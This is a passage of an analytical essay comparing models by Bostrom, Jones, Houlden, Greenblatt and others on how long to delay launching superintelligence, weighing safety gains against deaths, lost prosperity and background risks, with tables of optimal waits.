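People can also launch later, and a version of the model that allows this is much less reckless. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for different starting risks, and these are the results when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

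| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
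| Risk at launch, on the last set of assumptions | 5% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 21.4% |

The first row's wait of 8.1 months differs slightly from the stopping rule's result, which is not to wait, for two reasons. The risk in Bostrom's model falls by a full 10% each year, slightly faster than it would at a continuous rate of 10%. People in the model also still die after a successful launch, though rarely, so they lose slightly less by waiting.

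Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit is centuries away and counts for less, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate. But if life after launch is much better, impatient people want to reach it sooner. Risk aversion makes them more careful again, since few people would accept a 50% chance of dying for a 50% chance of doubling their lifespan.

The rate of safety progress matters more than any of these. With a starting risk of 20% and no discounting, the best wait is zero if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, 2.6 years if it removes 50%, and 9.5 months if it removes 99%. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates because very slow progress removes too little risk to justify waiting, while very fast progress removes most of it early.

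For a single extra year, these results are less decisive than they look. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, people can expect about 1,120 years of life whether AI is launched now or in a year, with a difference of less than one year between the two options.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million, which is three times the real number. That rate is an average over 40 years, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate for the next few years, and no other change, the stopping rule favours a much longer wait of about ten years, or somewhat less because today's population will age in the meantime.

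### What the model leaves out

Bostrom's model sets future generations aside, and he offers it as one part of a larger moral calculation rather than a complete ethical view. In the replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers argued that the model fails even for people alive today, because they care about more than how long they will live. They also want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. One reader thought the conclusion that people should gamble on AI was built into the assumptions that only living people matter and that only AI can make them nearly immortal.

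Bostrom answered that voters and governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies without accepting it. His paper also discusses concern for relatives, which he expects to roughly cancel out because people love their parents as well as their children. That seems right for relatives who already exist, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. Many people seem to have that wish, though those replying to the paper argued at length about how strongly.

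Another reader pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. If powerful people aligned AI with themselves, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude, and the model doesn't account for that. Someone replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. The first reader objected that powerful people also enjoy dominance.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

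In 2003, Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. His paper "Astronomical Waste" estimates that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, or vastly more if computers can support minds. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a negligible fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

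The 2003 paper also noted that people who care only about those who already exist would have to balance safety against speed. Bostrom's newer paper works out that case. So the two papers disagree much less than their conclusions suggest, and mostly about whose lives count.

For someone who accepts the 2003 argument, lost time matters very little in itself. The only serious risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, so the lower hazards in the stopping rule apply.

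The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much a cut in existential risk is worth. He argues in "High risk, low reward", as summarized by Harris in *Summary*, that such a cut does more good if humanity is already fairly safe. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only a few more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 5 years on average. If the risk in later centuries is 0.1%, the same cut adds about 1,000 years. Waiting for safer AI is therefore worth far more if a safe launch also removes most later dangers, as Binder's model assumes.

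### Lost prosperity

The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can run an advanced AI system for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to extra consumption, and they should switch the system off once

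value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / extinction risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra money:

| How fast the benefit of extra consumption falls | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
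| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never switch the system on. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

If the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, even infinite wealth isn't worth much existential risk, because there is a limit to how good money can make a life. But Jones writes that falls in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both are about whether people live or die. AI that saves lives can therefore justify much larger risks than AI that only makes people rich.

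Jones's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm from waiting a year, which would postpone the gains from AI but not lose them. If society discounts the future by 2% a year, the delay is as bad as an extinction risk of about 0.2% in the logarithmic case and about 0.03% with a risk aversion of 2, so lost prosperity alone is a fairly weak reason to hurry.

*‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, adds a pause to the model. A six-month pause lowers the yearly extinction risk of running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows by 2% a year during the pause. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, with losses of up to about 0.4% of the value of the future. In the best case it gained 3.27%. Houlden first found that if society could choose the length of the pause, it should usually not pause at all, but a coding error, corrected in August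 2025, had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

### Greenblatt's exchange rates

In his discussion with Matthew Barnett about a two-year pause, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that if only people alive today matter, each year of delay is as bad as 0.5% of them dying. By the same measure, an AI takeover is as bad as about 60% of them dying, because roughly half would die and some of the rest might live badly under AI rule. On these estimates, a year's delay does more good than harm if it reduces takeover risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which is roughly one fortieth of Greenblatt's starting risk of 30%.

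On these figures, the two-year pause does much more good than harm. The harm is equivalent to 1% of people dying, while cutting takeover risk by 10 to 15 points prevents the equivalent of 6% to 9% of people dying.

In a separate discussion, Greenblatt accepted about 0.1% of existential risk to avoid a year of delay, taking the long-term future into account as well. This figure assumes that the US government is already acting strongly against misalignment and has delayed AI for years. Most of the 0.1% comes from a chance of about 1% a year that an outside shock ruins this arrangement and leaves worse people in charge of AI. If such a shock raised existential risk by 10 percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points. Ignoring shocks, Greenblatt would accept only 0.002%.

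0.1% of the world's population is about 8 million people, and 0.002% is about 160,000, roughly the number who die each day. Someone who thought only of people alive today would accept a far larger loss than that to get cures a year sooner. The 0.002% figure makes sense only if the future beyond their lifetimes matters a great deal.

Another participant called 0.1% very aggressive, arguing that no government would knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction to get AGI a year earlier, and that most societies would probably accept no more than about 0.01%. Greenblatt replied that governments already live with large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. Status quo bias may also matter, because people who would refuse to add a 0.1% risk to gain a year might also refuse to wait a year to remove the same risk.

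These views imply very different prices for a year. The table shows how much a year's wait would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile, with a 20% starting risk where one is needed:

| What counts | Fall in risk that repays a year's wait, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today, at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 2.0 |
| Lives of people alive today, at the real death rate | 0.6 |
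| People alive today, on Greenblatt's figures | 0.8 |
| Prosperity alone, on Jones's figures | 0.03–0.2 |
| Greenblatt's overall trade-off, with outside shocks | 0.1 |
| The critic's guess at what society would accept | 0.01 |
| Greenblatt's overall trade-off, without shocks | 0.002 |
| All possible future people ("Astronomical Waste") | 0.0000001 |

The rows don't all refer to the same outcome, since Greenblatt's first figure is for takeover and others are for extinction or existential catastrophe. But the differences between the figures are far too large for this to explain. Even the highest estimate of the harm from waiting a year is below some published estimates of the value of a late year, and roughly equal to the upper estimate for a year before AGI.

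### Does the world get more dangerous while it waits?

The yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity is probably small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Natural pandemics have about a one-in-10,000 chance, as do all other natural disasters combined, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Together, these risks come to about 0.003% a year. The paper's guess is that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, which is about 300 times that yearly total.

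New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the risk this century from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and the risks from other technologies, foreseen and unforeseen, at similar levels, for a total of about 8%. Spread evenly over a century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, so the stopping rule's 0.1% row is a reasonable central case for someone concerned with humanity's survival.

But these risks won't be spread evenly over time, because they depend on when somebody invents each technology. A year's wait might add no risk, or it might be the year in which cheap bioweapons appear. One argument for building AI first is that people would then face only the risk from AI, since a safe superintelligence could protect them from the other technologies. If it came last, they would have to survive every danger in turn. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that hurrying also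 leaves less time for alignment, and favors slowing all the dangerous technologies together.

AI itself could also raise the background risk. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialised AI systems could enable more people to make bioweapons, and governments could go to war over who controls the technology, but better medicine would take longer to have an effect. If the yearly background risk rose from 0.1% to 1%, the best wait in the earlier example would fall from 30 years to 8.

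The background risk during an extra year depends on how AI progress is delayed. Slowing all progress also delays the dangerous systems that come just before AGI, whereas if developers pause at the threshold of AGI, those systems already exist and the world has to live with them for another year. A late pause is usually better for alignment, but it has a higher background risk.

That isn't enough to rule out a late pause. Bostrom tried doubling the death rate once AGI becomes available, from 2.5% to 5% a year. With AGI available now and a 20% starting risk, the best pause fell from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. With a 50% starting risk, it stayed at 1.3 years. The doubling would add about 200 million deaths a year. The Second World War killed around 3% of the world's people over six years, or half a percent a year, so the best pause is still longer than six months even when the added deaths are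 several times the war's annual rate.

War could do more damage through its effect on AI than through the deaths it causes directly. Countries at war are unlikely to cooperate on safety or let inspectors into their data centres. If waiting a year makes a conflict between the United States and China more likely, that could cancel some of the safety gained. None of the existential risk estimates above would include this effect.

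### Who bears the delay

A year's wait mainly harms people who are close to death. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within the year. If the risk from launching is 20% and falls at 10% a year, the stopping rule implies that this person should want to launch at once. At that rate of decline, they would accept a risk as high as 33%. A 20-year-old, whose chance of dying within the year is about 0.07%, should want to wait roughly two decades if the risk starts at 20%.

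Poor and ill people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it fails, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. Jones makes a similar point about money, that a given rise in income does more for someone who has very little. Poor countries have younger populations, which favors a later launch, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

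One objection is that a life of about seventy years is complete, and that dying before then is the real misfortune. Young people would then have the strongest claim and would lose the most from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because it assumes that old age will always be as hard as it is now. A study of hospital patients aged 80 and over found that most valued their time even in poor health, with more than two-thirds willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

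Not all older people want AI sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent and, at 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65. Someone of that age in a rich country has about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year, so under the stopping rule, with the same falling risk, they should also want to wait several years. Only people who are much older or seriously ill have a clear personal interest in launching at a 20% risk.

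The argument from poverty also assumes that the benefits would reach poor people. If a few companies or governments control the first superintelligent systems, an early launch might help the worst off very little. An extra year to settle who controls AI and who shares in its wealth could help them more than getting the technology sooner.

### Which benefits could continue

Most of these losses would be smaller if people could keep benefiting from AI during a pause on frontier development. Greenblatt's pause and the AI Futures Project's Plan A would both limit how capable AI gets but let companies keep selling it. Biologists, for example, could go on using the best existing models to look for drugs.

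If systems held at that level could eventually prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would, each year of waiting would cause half as many deaths. At the real death rate, the hazard would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, and the best wait under the stopping rule would rise from 10 years to more than 16. Even the prospect of a medical breakthrough would lengthen the best wait, because people who expect to live longer have more time to wait. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which people's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone launches it. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3.

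One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper treats progress in longevity medicine only as a side case, although it is the main alternative to superintelligence for saving the same lives. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a later launch, but noted that it has been slow so far. AI might speed it up before reaching superintelligence, which Bostrom counts as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

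The length of the pause is harder to control. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. For anyone who needs the cures, a permanent ban is as bad as a failed launch. We can include this danger in the stopping rule by adding it to the hazard. If every year of pausing carried a 1% chance that nobody ever restarted, someone who put the background risk at 0.1% would want to wait about 7 years instead of 30. The danger is smallest when one company pauses alone, since its pause ends when a rival catches up, and largest under a strict worldwide ban.
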